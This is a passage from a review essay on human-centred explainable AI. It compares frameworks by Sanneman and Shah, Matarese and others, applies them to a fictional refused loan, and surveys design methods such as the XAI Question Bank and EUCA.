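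| 3. Projection | What it will do next, or would do if something changed | Battery power left after each possible task | How the rover would classify the rock in different light |

The same information can belong to different levels depending on how it is used. A plan is level 1 when it is a program's final result, but level 3 when a robot is already carrying it out, because it then tells people what the robot will do next. Feature attributions from LIME are level 2, and the counterfactual about a £45,000 income is level 3.

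The framework uses Endsley's goal-directed task analysis to find out what a particular person needs. The analyst breaks the person's main goals into smaller ones, lists the decisions each goal involves, and works out what the person must perceive, comprehend and project to make each decision. For example, to decide whether the rover should visit another site, the engineer needs to know how much charge it has, how much the journey will use, and whether enough will remain for the work there.

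This is the most concrete method in the three frameworks for determining information needs. But it relies on people studying the task before anyone uses the system, so it identifies what engineers in this job generally need without accounting for what a particular engineer already knows at the time of use.

The analysis also helps designers decide what to leave out, since irrelevant information can confuse people and add to their workload. The 2022 version adds advice on how much and how often to explain, and on how to match people's trust to the system's abilities. It also adds ways to measure workload and trust. Designers can't assume that explanations will save effort, because studies cited in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) disagree on whether more transparent AI reduces people's workload, increases it, or has little effect.

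Sanneman and Shah propose measuring success with a version of the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, another of Endsley's methods. Researchers run a simulation of the task, freeze it at random moments and ask participants what is going on. The questions come from the task analysis, so a wrong answer reveals a need that the explanations have not met. In the example, researchers could ask the engineer what the rover's battery level is, how much power it needs to reach the next site, and whether it can get there and still do the work.

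The technique compares people's answers with the true state of the world. This is easy for the battery, and researchers can check a level 3 answer by changing the inputs and running the system again. Level 2 is harder when the model is opaque. If researchers ask why a neural network refused an applicant, they may have to take the correct answer from SHAP or another post-hoc method. If that method's explanation is unfaithful, a participant who remembers it would still be marked correct.

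The framework also doesn't include a method for generating explanations. It sorts existing methods by level and leaves designers to combine them. When Sanneman and Shah introduced it, they knew of no single system that could handle all three levels.

### A question about the laundry

Matarese and colleagues describe how a system should produce an explanation. They divide the work among three modules that run in sequence, and illustrate them with a household robot that looks after an elderly man. The robot decides to wash the delicate clothes and carries them to the machine. The man sees clothes left in the hamper and asks why the robot didn't take them all.

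The interpreter turns his question into a fact, that the robot left some clothes behind, and a foil, that it took them all. The wording of this question reveals the foil. When the wording doesn't, the suggested fallbacks are the negation of the fact and the normal case.

The generation module then looks for an answer in three steps:

1. It searches for chains of causes that connect the fact and the foil, taking the robot's own objectives into account.
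2. It puts these chains in context and keeps those that suit the owner's information needs and the current state of the robot and its surroundings.
3. If several explanations remain, it selects one using preferences that psychologists have found in people, for instance for recent or controllable causes.

In the example, the second step leaves only one explanation. The owner doesn't know that the robot is washing only delicates.

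Finally, the providing module chooses how to communicate the answer, such as through speech or a picture on a tablet. The robot in this example speaks, repeating the fact and adding the cause: "I did not take all the clothes because I am cleaning the delicates."

The architecture specifies the order of the work and what each module passes to the next, but it includes no algorithm for finding the causal chains. According to the paper, it can in theory support any AI technique, and the generation module would need the most adaptation. Much of the work specific to each technique therefore remains to be done in that module.

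The selection step is also incomplete, because the framework doesn't rank the preference for controllable causes against the preference for recent ones. Suppose the owner set the machine to a delicate wash in the morning and the drum became full a moment ago. The setting is the more controllable cause but the full drum is the more recent, so the framework doesn't determine which one the explanation should cite.

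### How would the robot know what you don't know?

The laundry example works because the robot correctly guesses what its owner doesn't know. But he could have asked the same question for other reasons. He might know that this is a delicate wash and wonder why the robot left his silk shirt behind, or he might want to know why it isn't washing everything today. In either case, the robot's answer would be true but wouldn't help him.

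Matarese and colleagues say the robot needs a "theory of mind", a model of what the user knows and believes. At a minimum, this model would record what the user can perceive and what the robot has already explained. They describe users' information needs as one of the most challenging issues their framework raises, and leave the solution to future work.

They compare this step to model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017 for robots that make plans. The robot has its own model of the task and an estimate of the person's model. If its plan is best under its own model but not under the person's, it looks for changes to the person's model that would make the plan best there too. These changes are the explanation. In the laundry example, the only change needed is to add the fact that the robot's current goal is to wash the delicates.

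The 2024 book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes tests of this idea. In one experiment, participants saw a map of a building and judged whether a simulated robot's route was possible and whether it was the best one. They could ask for details missing from their map, and were penalised for wrong answers. Most judged the routes correctly. In another experiment, participants explained a route to a teammate whose map might be different, and many naturally gave the kind of explanation that the method computes.

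Model reconciliation is more precise than the architecture's second step because it defines which information closes the gap. But it needs an estimate of the person's model, and the gaps are easy to define on a map. In *Not all users are the same* (2021), a robot learns a separate model for each type of user in a simulated disaster rescue. Explanations tailored to the participant's type shortened the interaction by about a sixth, compared with explanations designed to suit every type. But the researchers had assigned the types and trained participants accordingly, so the study didn't test the robot with strangers who fit no type.

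Matarese and colleagues favour another approach, shared perception, in which the robot tracks how its view of the surroundings differs from its partner's. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* presents a mathematical model of this approach and tests it in a game where people build Lego towers with advice from a robot. Tracking what its owner can see would help a robot detect that they have missed an object, but wouldn't show whether they know what counts as a delicate fabric.

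### What happened when they built it

*XAI in HRI* (Matarese, 2023), a doctoral thesis, revises the framework and tests parts of it. Information needs now include the person's expertise, their familiarity with the robot and their past interactions with it. If someone repeats a question, the robot can give a more detailed answer.

A new example shows how a shared task can reveal what a person needs from an explanation. A robot and its owner, Bob, are assembling furniture from the same instructions. The robot hands him 5 cm screws, and he asks why. Bob doesn't say what he expected instead (the foil), but the robot infers it from the instructions, which call for 10 cm screws in the next step. It replies that it can't see the 10 cm screws. Bob looks up, finds them behind a piece of furniture, and realises that they were hidden from the robot.

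In the thesis, Matarese considers the framework unsuitable for factory robots whose movements should be clear without explanation, and for diagnostic systems that experts query in a fixed format. The framework relies on a back-and-forth between the explainer and the explainee, which these systems don't allow.

In the first experiment, 22 people each played the board game Connect 4 with a humanoid robot, iCub, as their teammate against a computer. The participant proposed a move, and iCub agreed or suggested another. In the final phase, iCub justified its suggestions with counterfactuals, showing a board similar to the current one on which it would have made the participant's move. For half of the participants, it picked the closest match from more than 11,000 boards. For the other half, it picked from about 200 boards from the participant's own games.

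The boards from shared games matched less exactly but were more persuasive. Participants in that group who disagreed with iCub adopted its move significantly more often than they kept their own, while the other group showed no such difference. The effect was strongest among people who had played badly on their own. *Ex(plainable) Machina* (Matarese, Cocchella and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two kinds of explanation led to similar team performance, and warns of the potential danger when non-experts interact with an expert robot that explains itself. The experiment shows that explanations based on shared history can influence people, but it does not show that they meet people's information needs.

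The thesis then tests how much people learn. Participants had 30 minutes to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant, and could ask an artificial agent what it would do and why. The agent chose its actions with a decision tree. In the classical version, the agent cited the most important condition in the tree that it hadn't already used. In the adaptive version, it looked for the branch where the path to its suggestion split from the path to the action the participant had just proposed. This implements contrastive explanation, with the agent's suggestion as the fact, the participant's action as the foil, and the branch as the difference between them.

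Participants then took a test on how the plant worked, and Matarese found no clear difference in scores between the two versions. Only 21 people worked with a computer agent and 21 with iCub, or about ten per version for each agent, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Surprisingly, people who learned without any agent did better on the test than three of the four groups who could ask for explanations, although they had caused more faults in the simulated plant during training. Matarese suspects that the expert agents discouraged people from exploring.

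Neither experiment tested the hardest parts of the framework. Participants stated their own move before the robot responded, so it never had to infer a foil from a vague question. Instead of inferring their information needs, it used a record of past games in Connect 4 and the participant's proposed action in the power plant task. Matarese reports that Stange and colleagues built on the framework in 2022 to create a dialogue model that lets a robot answer questions by referring to its internal state.

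### Letting the recipient disagree

All of these frameworks assume that the system's account is basically right and that the recipient has to come to understand it. *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) offers a formal definition in which the recipient can also challenge that account. It describes a situation as a set of features, S = {f₁, …, fₙ}. The explainer and the explainee each attend to some of these features, which make up their "situation model". Each also has a view of relevance, the reason for selecting those features. Relevance can rest on single features, clusters of features, beliefs that allow predictions, or policies that link situations to actions.

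An explanation succeeds when the explainer's and explainee's situation models and views of what is relevant overlap enough. The purpose is often to let the explainee act. The overlap is always partial and provisional. Either person can work towards it by pointing out features or giving reasons, and the explainee can dispute the features or ask what would happen if one were absent.

Baber and his co-authors apply this to a screen for loan decisions that lists the bank's rules and shows which ones each application meets. They find its written explanation clear and concise, but it isn't apparent whether a user could ask what would happen if an applicant changed the details that fell short. *Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (2024) develops the approach into an interface where people state their own preferences and compare them with those behind a computer's recommendation.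 After a user trial, the researchers believed users could understand how their preferences might affect the recommendations. The definition allows for disagreement but doesn't include a measure of how much overlap is enough.

### The refused loan in three frameworks

The fictional bank refused a woman who earned £30,000 and had larger debts than average. Each of the three main frameworks can be applied to her case.

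In Ciatto and colleagues' framework, M is the bank's network, A is the woman, and an explanation is a simpler model that agrees with the network on the inputs in Z. If Z contains only her application, the rule "refuse everyone" has perfect fidelity, since it gives the same output as the network. The rule is also very easy to understand, so it meets the formal conditions even though it gives her no information about why she was refused.

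A larger Z helps. Combining incomes of £30,000 and £45,000 with the woman's debts and average debts gives four cases. The bank refuses both applicants on £30,000 and accepts both on £45,000. "Refuse everyone" is now wrong about half of them, while "lend to anyone who earns at least £45,000" is right about all four. The same rule with a threshold of £35,000 is also right about all four, so the woman can't learn from these cases which figure is closer to the truth. The framework specifies how to check a proposed explanation against the bank's model but not which cases to check, and that choice can affect which explanation she receives.

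An analyst following Sanneman and Shah would begin with the woman's goal, to borrow money, and her options. She could dispute the refusal, change something and reapply, or go to another bank. To dispute it, she needs to see the income and debts on file, her score and the pass mark (level 1). She also needs to know that her income and debts both counted against her, and that her income mattered more (level 2). Before she reapplies, she needs to know that she would have been approved with an income of £45,000, but not with average debts (level 3). Researchers could test the explanation by asking her whether paying her debts down to the average would have changed the result.

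This gives the bank a useful list of what an explanation should contain and a way to check whether she has understood it. The list doesn't specify how to extract the reasons from an opaque network, or which method to trust if two give conflicting reasons. The framework was also designed for people and AI systems that work as a team, which describes a loan officer better than an applicant, whose interests may conflict with the bank's.

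In the architecture of Matarese and colleagues, the woman can ask why the bank refused her. The interpreter treats the refusal as the fact and an approval as the foil. If she asks why the bank refused her but accepted her neighbour, her question doesn't fit this scheme, because the interpreter requires a foil that didn't happen. The generation module finds that her income and her debts both contributed. Which one it should give her depends on whether she suspects an error, plans to reapply or thinks the bank has treated her unfairly, and the framework doesn't explain how to find this out.

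If both causes remain after that step, the module prefers the more recent and controllable one. Suppose she borrowed money for a car last month. Her debts are then the more recent cause, and probably the easier one for her to control, so the system tells her that the bank refused her because of them. She pays them down to the average, applies again with 45 points, and is refused again. Running the model once with average debts would have exposed the problem, but the architecture has no step for checking an explanation against the model before giving it.

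## Does the literature bear out the charge that solutions are ad hoc?

Matarese and colleagues cite three works to support their charge: Miller's survey of the social sciences, the formal definition of explanation by Ciatto and colleagues, and the 2020 paper that introduced Sanneman and Shah's situation awareness framework. Each argues for a particular way of thinking about explanation, and none surveys how XAI researchers work, so they are weak evidence of what most of the field does.

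### Tracing the citations

Matarese and colleagues cite Miller twice, for slightly different claims. In their introduction, they say that most solutions so far are not completely human-centred, which is a claim about the systems people build. Later, they say that the field has not reached a complete human-centred characterisation, which is a claim about theory.

Miller's work gives some support to the first claim. He complained that most research stopped at identifying causes, and most of the papers in his 2017 review with two colleagues didn't use social science. But this evidence is four years older than the charge. The second claim is hard to check because Matarese and colleagues don't specify what a complete characterisation would contain.

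They cite Ciatto and colleagues for the rapid growth in frameworks that consider users and in studies inspired by the social sciences. But Ciatto and colleagues don't count these frameworks or studies either. They discuss six earlier works, mainly to show that researchers define "explanation" and "interpretation" inconsistently, and conclude that a coherent framework "has not yet emerged". This supports the idea that something general was missing, though what was missing, in their account, was an agreed set of definitions. On trends, they remark only that some authors want the field to consider the social side of explanation. They also don't use "ad hoc" as a criticism, since they say that explaining a model's behaviour means creating "ad-hoc metaphors" that make it easier for the observer to understand.

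The citation of Sanneman and Shah (2020) matters most because it has to support the claim that researchers prefer ad-hoc solutions, but their paper doesn't make this claim. They divide several existing frameworks into two groups. Some start from the AI system, for instance by sorting explanations by the type of error it made. Others start from people, but mostly from their roles. Sanneman and Shah present their own framework as more general because it applies whatever a person's role is. This implies that they found the existing frameworks too narrow, but not that they considered them ad hoc.

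The work that Matarese and colleagues cite does contain a complaint that few researchers have produced explanations that fully take account of a user's context and task. This means that explanations are not tailored enough, which is almost the opposite of the point they cite it for. Both complaints can be true, since a chart designed for data scientists can be tied to that audience without adapting to what a particular data scientist already knows.

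Matarese and colleagues make their most specific charge when they say that complex solutions are ad hoc, each built for a particular AI technique, context of use and audience. They give no citation for this, so it is best read as their own observation. Their bibliography includes a possible counterexample, the design and evaluation framework by Mohseni and co-authors, which they cite for a different point. Matarese and colleagues call their own proposal a general framework, although it is meant for human-robot interaction.

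### Two versions of the charge

The charge could still be true even though its citations are weak. Matarese and colleagues write that a more general approach is missing, which suggests that nobody has proposed a general framework. Later surveys contradict this. They largely support a different version of the charge, that many people have proposed general frameworks but researchers rarely reuse, test or compare them. The evidence is better for the lack of testing and comparison than for the lack of reuse.

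Suffian, Stepin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, searched four databases for work published between 2018 and mid-May 2023. They found 327 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 82 papers in full and kept 63. They then added 12 from bibliographies and colleagues' suggestions.

Their 75 papers show the growth that Matarese and colleagues described. Only five date from 2018 and six from 2019, but the number rose steadily from 2020 and jumped in 2022. Eleven papers offer theoretical guidelines for designing human-centred frameworks, 23 propose ways of designing explanations, and 27 are user studies or interviews. A few papers belong to more than one group. Suffian and colleagues also saw a marked trend towards devising new methods rather than applying or evaluating existing ones.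 Their search may have exaggerated this trend, because its terms included "generate", "framework" and "develop", which favour papers that create something.

A scoping review from December 2025 maps the published research on XAI frameworks. The reviewers followed a standard checklist for such reviews, gathered 73 papers and asked what the frameworks contain, what drives their development and how people can use them in practice. They brought the frameworks together in a unified model, with guiding questions to help designers identify, compare and select a framework for each stage of their work. They also found gaps in how researchers develop and evaluate frameworks.

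Designers need a guide like this only if there are many frameworks to choose from. But a unified model of frameworks isn't a general framework for explanation. The bank's designers could use it to find a method for studying what applicants need to know and another for testing the result, but it wouldn't give the refused applicant any information about her loan.

### Ad hoc in what respect?

The surveys also provide evidence on the three respects in which Matarese and colleagues called solutions ad hoc. The charge is weakest for the AI technique. Of the 75 papers Suffian and colleagues surveyed, 49 deal with a specific task, such as classification or recommendation. Of those 49, 20% use feature scores alone, 27% use counterfactuals alone, and 37% use a hybrid of the two. So about five in six use the kinds of explanation that the fictional bank could give for its refusal. Suffian and colleagues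 note that LIME and SHAP are common choices for feature scores, and LIME isn't tied to one AI technique.

However, researchers have mostly used these methods on a narrow range of data. According to the survey, 57% of the data was in tables, like a loan application, while images made up 8% and text 6%. About half of the papers dealt only with classification. A method can be general in principle even if researchers have hardly tried it with people on more than one type of problem.

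Some of the systems in the survey were built for one context or audience. Zhu and colleagues designed a framework to help game designers create games together with AI. Akula and colleagues' framework lets people explore counterfactuals for images through dialogue. Cabour and colleagues proposed a more ambitious architecture that covers the user's mental model and way of thinking, the interface, the system's own processes and a component that produces explanations. It isn't tied to a single type of explanation.

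*Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on context. It collects recommendations for designers, such as "do not overwhelm the user" or "indicate decision certainty level". The researchers searched two databases for papers from before November 2023 and got 592 results. Of the 220 papers they read, 62 gave design principles, and 35 of those presented the principles as specifically about human-centred explainable AI.

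Fifteen of the 35 papers were about healthcare, and others were about insurance, education, weather forecasting and public art. Yet the principles in 23 of the 35 were meant to apply generally. Only seven of these 23 papers had no particular domain, while the other 16 started from one domain and offered their principles for use in others. One of the 16, for example, was about a cycling app and adapted guidelines from Google.

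Many researchers wanted to produce general advice, contrary to what "ad hoc" suggests, but they often derived it from a single setting. A principle from a study of hospital doctors might suit a bank's loan officers, who also use software to help them make decisions about other people. It might also depend on something particular to medicine, such as the doctors' training. Researchers can only find out by testing the principle with loan officers.

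Hughes and colleagues offer indirect evidence on whether solutions are ad hoc. They split compound principles, such as a demand for explanations to be "timely and adapted" to people's expertise, which turned 246 principles into 330. They then sorted these into 43 types. The types varied little by domain or intended users, and none came only from papers meant for a specific application. This suggests that researchers in different fields often arrive at similar advice.

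Some of the agreement may arise because the categories are broad. The type "adaptable" covers both letting users customise an explanation and building a system that supports joint decisions. Another type is "appropriately simple". Two teams can agree that explanations should be simple and still build very different ones, and Hughes and colleagues admit that it is difficult to specify how to design for appropriate simplicity or measure it reliably.

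The sorting also depends on judgement. An independent researcher assigned the principles to the same 43 types, and her choices matched the original ones with a kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Many of the disagreements arose because she was an expert in human-computer interaction but not in explanation algorithms.

The evidence on audience is mixed. Twelve of the 35 papers dealt with explanations for clinicians, and 15 with explanations for people without expertise in the domain. Seven didn't specify the users' expertise. One of these seven, by Sokol and Flach, contributed 42 of the 330 principles, more than any other paper. One of its principles is that the complexity of an explanation should suit the recipient. Like Ciatto and colleagues' definition, this leaves the designer to find out what each audience needs.

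### How human-centred is the work?

The charge also says that XAI lacks a complete human-centred characterisation, and this half has held up better. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues still found no set definition of human-centred explainable AI. Some of the principles they collected were about how to run a design project, some about how people interact with a system, and others about which explanation method to choose. Papers often mixed several of these.

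The largest share, 137 of the 330 principles (42%), concerned the explanation methods and what they should show. Only 54 (16%) were about human factors such as biases, prior knowledge and the setting in which people use the system. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these human factors need more research. They also propose defining human-centred explainable AI as a design process instead of a type of explanation method.

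The count covers only papers that present their principles as human-centred explainable AI. It excludes 27 others that gave principles for explainable AI or human-centred design separately, and these may contain more about people. The result is still surprising for papers that use the human-centred label.

Researchers also often leave people out of part of the design process. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) compares 53 publications with a widely used international standard for human-centred design, which calls for involving people both in analysing what users need and in evaluating the design. Only 17% of the publications did both.

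A research project differs from product development, as the survey acknowledges, and a team may have good reasons to study only one stage. But a team that skips the analysis has to guess what its users need to know. If it skips the evaluation, it won't find out whether the explanation meets that need.

### Few comparisons, many new proposals

Hughes and colleagues give the clearest evidence that researchers don't compare their proposals. They found that many papers present design principles from their own studies without relating them to existing ones. For example, Gu and colleagues recommended letting users trace how an explanation came about, but didn't cite Sokol and Flach, who had already made a similar recommendation. By contrast, a paper by He and colleagues recommended tailoring explanations to the user and cited Miller, who had argued for the same thing.

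When teams don't make these connections, readers can't easily tell a new finding from a repeated one. A repeated finding can make a principle more credible, for example when two teams independently find that doctors and insurance customers want to trace an explanation. But someone has to notice that the findings match and check whether both teams mean the same thing by "trace".

Several reviewers have tried to bring the work together. Mueller and colleagues published an early review of the literature on explanation in 2019 and also condensed human-centred research into 14 design principles. Hughes and colleagues criticise two later attempts, by Chromik and Butz and by Laato and colleagues, for not showing clearly how they derived their recommendations from the papers they reviewed.

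Other reviews focus on particular kinds of evidence. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) covers empirical studies, and *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) covers user studies. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) examines the interfaces through which people receive explanations. Most of these reviews also end with a new proposal.

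| Review | What it covers | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chromik and Butz (2021) | 91 papers on how people interact with explanations | Four design principles |
| Laato and colleagues (2022) | 25 papers on explaining AI to end users | 16 design recommendations |
| *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | Empirical studies | A framework with three stages: identify the design goal, design the interface, evaluate it with people |
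| Cappuccio and colleagues | Explanation user interfaces | HERMES, a framework for designing and evaluating them |
| *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* | 65 user studies | Design goals for AI novices and data experts, as an extension of existing frameworks |
| Scoping review of December 2025 | 73 papers on XAI frameworks | A unified model and guiding questions for choosing a framework |
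| Hughes and colleagues | 330 principles from 35 papers | A definition and ten characteristics of good explanations |

The proposals don't necessarily contradict one another, since a list of principles and a three-stage procedure serve different purposes. A team could follow the three stages and use the principles during the second. But a designer who wants general advice now has to choose between several sources. The reviews may therefore have added to the problem they were meant to solve, except where they build on earlier frameworks or help people choose between them.

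### What testing and reuse would require

Suffian and colleagues also sorted papers by how they evaluate explanations, using Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. They list 31 papers under evaluation with people and nine under formal measures that need no human feedback. Only four appear under evaluation in a real application, which usually involves experts in the field. One of these describes a user-centred diagnostic system, and another is Zhu and colleagues' work with game designers.

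A successful user study may provide little evidence about the framework behind an explanation. If the bank follows a framework and applicants understand the resulting explanation, its designers might still have produced an equally good one without the framework. To test the framework, researchers could ask some design teams to use it and others to work as they normally would, then compare how well applicants understand each group's explanations. To test whether the framework is general, they would have to repeat the comparison with other AI techniques, contexts and audiences.

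This is a demanding standard, and a formal definition like Ciatto and colleagues' needs a different kind of test. In their own check, they showed that the definition could describe a wide range of methods, but not that it would help anyone build a better method.

There is less evidence about reuse. Neither Suffian and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues count how often one team uses another's framework. Citation counts would be a poor substitute, because researchers often cite a framework without adopting it. Matarese and colleagues, for example, cite Sanneman and Shah's approach to choosing information but consider shared perception more appropriate.

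Some researchers do build on earlier work. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applies and extends the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that people ask about AI systems. Stange and colleagues extended Matarese and colleagues' architecture and used it as the basis for a robot's dialogue model. This is a normal way to make progress, but when an extended framework works well, the improvement may come from the extension. The original still needs its own test.

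## How do design methods get from users' needs to an explanation?

A team can build a useful explanation without a general theory if it has a reliable way of finding out what its own users need. Researchers have proposed several procedures for this, which differ mainly in whether the team starts with a description of the user, a theory of how people reason, users' questions, a set of sample explanations, or what users want to do.

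### Describing the user

The framework by Mohseni and co-authors starts by sorting users into AI novices, data experts and AI experts, each with their own design goals. Novices need help judging how far to trust a system, for example, while AI experts need to debug it. A design team then looks up suitable measures for its goal, such as whether users can predict the system's output. The team can then check whether it has met the goal, but it still has to choose a particular explanation method to suit that goal.

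In 2021, Markus Langer and colleagues described how an explanation comes to satisfy the person who receives it. An explanation method produces information, the information improves the person's understanding, and the understanding helps them get what they wanted, such as fair treatment. The context affects every step. A team can use this chain to find out why an explanation failed. If the refused loan applicant wanted to contest the decision and couldn't, the bank may have given her the wrong information, or she may have misunderstood it. But if the bank has no appeals procedure, a better explanation won't help her.

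Harini Suresh and colleagues, also in 2021, described people by what they know and what they want to achieve. In Liao and Varshney's summary, knowledge can be formal, instrumental (knowing how to use something) or personal, and can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. Aims include long-term goals (such as building trust), immediate objectives (such as contesting a decision) and specific tasks (such as spotting a mistake). This describes people more precisely than their role does, since two applicants with the same role and objective may know very different amounts about machine learning, but it too leaves the choice of method open.

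### Describing how people reason

In 2019, Danding Wang and colleagues built a framework from research on how people make decisions and where they go wrong. It links patterns of reasoning to explanation features that support them, and common biases to features that might counteract them. For example, a doctor who has just treated a rare disease may overestimate the chance that the next patient has it too. An explanation could correct for this by showing how common the disease is.

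The team can begin without interviews and can discover needs that users would never mention, since few people ask for protection from their own biases. This approach is also worth taking seriously because, as Liao and Varshney point out, designers tend to assume that people will work through every part of an explanation, when people often rely on mental shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues applied the framework to a diagnostic tool for intensive care and worked on its design with clinicians. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) still finds the framework too abstract to show a team how to turn theories of explanation into a design for a particular task. A follow-up paper by some of the framework's developers connected types of explanation to the goals of narrowing down causes, learning general patterns, and predicting or controlling an outcome. *EUCA* notes that these links also lacked evidence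 from users.

### Collecting users' questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They first reviewed existing explanation methods and worked out which questions each could answer. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know. From this work they built the XAI Question Bank, a list of about 50 questions in nine main categories. In 2021, Liao and colleagues added a guide that matches the categories to explanation methods. The table applies the question bank and the guide to the refused loan.

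| Category | What the applicant might ask | Ways to answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide in general? | A simple model that imitates it, or the features that matter most overall |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | LIME or SHAP, or similar applicants whom it also refused |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? | The features that kept her from approval, or typical approved applicants |
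| How to be that | What would I have to change to be approved? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the refusal? | Rules or ranges of values that guarantee the same result |
| What if | What if I paid off half my debts? | The model's output with that change |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures, or the uncertainty of each prediction |
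| Data | Which past applicants did it learn from? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What does a score of 30 mean for me? | Documentation of what the system does and how to use its results |

The last three categories cover facts about the system that explanation algorithms don't provide. For example, LIME can't show the applicant which customers are missing from the bank's data.

A designer who worked on a sales tool gave an example of why the distinction between "why" and "why not" matters. LIME could attribute a prediction that a pair of trousers would sell poorly to their boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

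The interviews produced 170 user questions. The original categories covered 124 of them, and another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 led to five new kinds of question, including how the system will change over time and what its technical terms mean.

However, the interviewees were designers reporting what users ask, so they may have missed some needs. For instance, they recalled only three questions about counterfactuals. The guide to methods also lacks direct evidence from users, because Liao and colleagues compiled it from surveys of the technical literature and revised it with feedback from five data scientists and XAI researchers. A team can therefore use it to learn that LIME gives the right kind of answer to a "why" question, but not whether a particular user will find that answer helpful.

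### A hospital risk score, from question to screen

Liao and colleagues built a four-step design process around the question bank and tried it on a system that predicts which patients are at high risk of an adverse event, such as an unplanned hospital stay. The system was intended for healthcare providers and used a neural network trained mainly on insurance claims.

First, the team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, asking them to imagine using the system and to say what they would want to know, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like. The interviews produced 54 questions, 12 of them from one participant who had a lot of experience with AI. She wanted to know why a patient was at risk and whether it was because they hadn't taken a drug as prescribed. She also asked what had worked for patients with the same risk profile, and which medical conditions the patients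 in the training data had. She said she needed to know the system's limits to judge when to rely more on her own experience.

The team then sorted the questions into categories and prioritized the most common ones. All nine participants had asked why the system made a prediction, and six had asked how to reduce the risk ("how to be that"). Five asked about the training data. Four asked about performance; they wanted to know which patients the system might get wrong, and none mentioned standard accuracy measures.

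Separately, the team drew up five requirements from the reasons people gave for their questions. Two of these were that the system should help users find the most actionable next step and that it should let them assess how reliable a prediction is. The reasons needed their own analysis because people asked the same question for different purposes. "Why" questions alone related to four of the five requirements.

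In the third step, designers and engineers chose a method for each priority category:

- For "why", the guide suggested LIME and SHAP among others, but the team picked a different feature attribution method because it could reuse code from an earlier project.
- For "how to be that", it chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, which finds the changes to a patient's features that would most alter the prediction.
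- For data, it wrote a short description of the training data, including which common types of data were missing.
- For performance, it decided to show the uncertainty of each prediction, because the engineers doubted that general statements about the model's weak spots would be reliable.

Finally, the team built a prototype and checked it against the five requirements. The first version listed risk factors to eliminate and how much eliminating each would lower the predicted risk. It included past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. In the interviews, one participant had warned that suggestions must be practical, joking that she couldn't start "calling everyone born in July". The engineers therefore stopped the method from suggesting features that can't change. With help from medical experts, the team also matched common risk factors with practical resources, such as programmes for quitting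 smoking and, for pneumonia risk, information about a vaccine and a link to order it.

The guide had led the team to a method that formally answered the right question, but the answer was of little use. The team noticed this only because it had also recorded why people asked. The case also suggests that designers are an imperfect substitute for users, because six of these nine participants asked how to change a prediction, a type of question that the 20 designers in the earlier study had rarely reported.

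The redesign shares a weakness with the loan counterfactual, because its advice is based on how the model behaves rather than on what would happen to the patient. Pneumonia might raise the score partly because frail people catch it more often, in which case a vaccine would help the patient less than someone reading the screen would expect. The advice therefore has to be justified by medical guidance, since the explanation can't justify it.

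Liao and colleagues describe only the first round of revisions. The final system and the last round of user research remain confidential, so their account doesn't establish whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

### Letting users choose from examples

People may struggle to ask for an explanation they have never seen. EUCA, the framework by Jin and colleagues, avoids this problem by showing users the options first. Its creators reviewed existing methods and selected eight forms of explanation that people can understand without technical knowledge:

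- three based on features: how much each one contributed, how the output changes with one of them, and how several interact;
- three based on examples: a similar case, a typical case and a counterfactual case;
- two based on rules: a list of if-then rules and a decision tree.

They added four kinds of supporting information (input, output, dataset and performance), bringing the total to 12. They then made a sample card for each and asked 32 laypeople to select and sort the cards for four tasks, in health, safety, finance and education.

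A design team can do the same with its own users. It makes cards for its task, asks users which ones they want and why, combines the chosen cards into a rough prototype, and revises it with the users. Each form of explanation comes with a list of algorithms that can produce it, so the final design should be possible to build.

The study also listed the strengths, weaknesses and suitable uses of each form. Participants found feature attribution easy to understand, but it can give people the illusion that the features caused the outcome. Counterfactual examples suit people who want to improve an outcome, though they can be confusing. EUCA suggests limiting them to features the user can control, a change the hospital team had to make to its first design.

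Jin and colleagues criticise the question bank for going straight from a user's question to a method, so users can't react until the team has designed or built something. This is a fair criticism of the 2020 paper, but the 2021 process includes prototypes and repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues also present EUCA as the first framework of its kind to consider both users and what is technically possible, although the question bank had already done this to some extent, since it started from a review of existing methods.

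Their stronger objection is that Liao and colleagues did not show that the suggested methods answer users' questions. But EUCA has a similar gap. Its cards show tidy examples, while a real model may produce an explanation that is long, unstable or unfaithful, so a user who picks a card might not want the explanation the model actually produces.

### Asking what people will do

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, begin with the actions that an explanation should support. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, and asked each to think aloud while looking at a mock-up of an AI system. The doctors had to choose a drug dose for a patient, and the teachers had to place students in courses.

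From the transcripts, Mansi and colleagues identified 12 categories of information that people wanted:

| Theme | Categories of information |
|---|---|
| What the model did | The variables behind the output; how other inputs would change it |
| How the system was made | Technical specification; its creators' assumptions; sources of data |
| The people and knowledge around it | Trusted outside sources; qualifications of its creators and users; other users' experiences; relationships with other users |
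| Responsibility | Where to get help; consequences for the user; consequences for others, such as patients |

They linked this information to 60 actions. Thirteen take place within the system, such as correcting an error in the data, and 17 outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the output with what one already knows.
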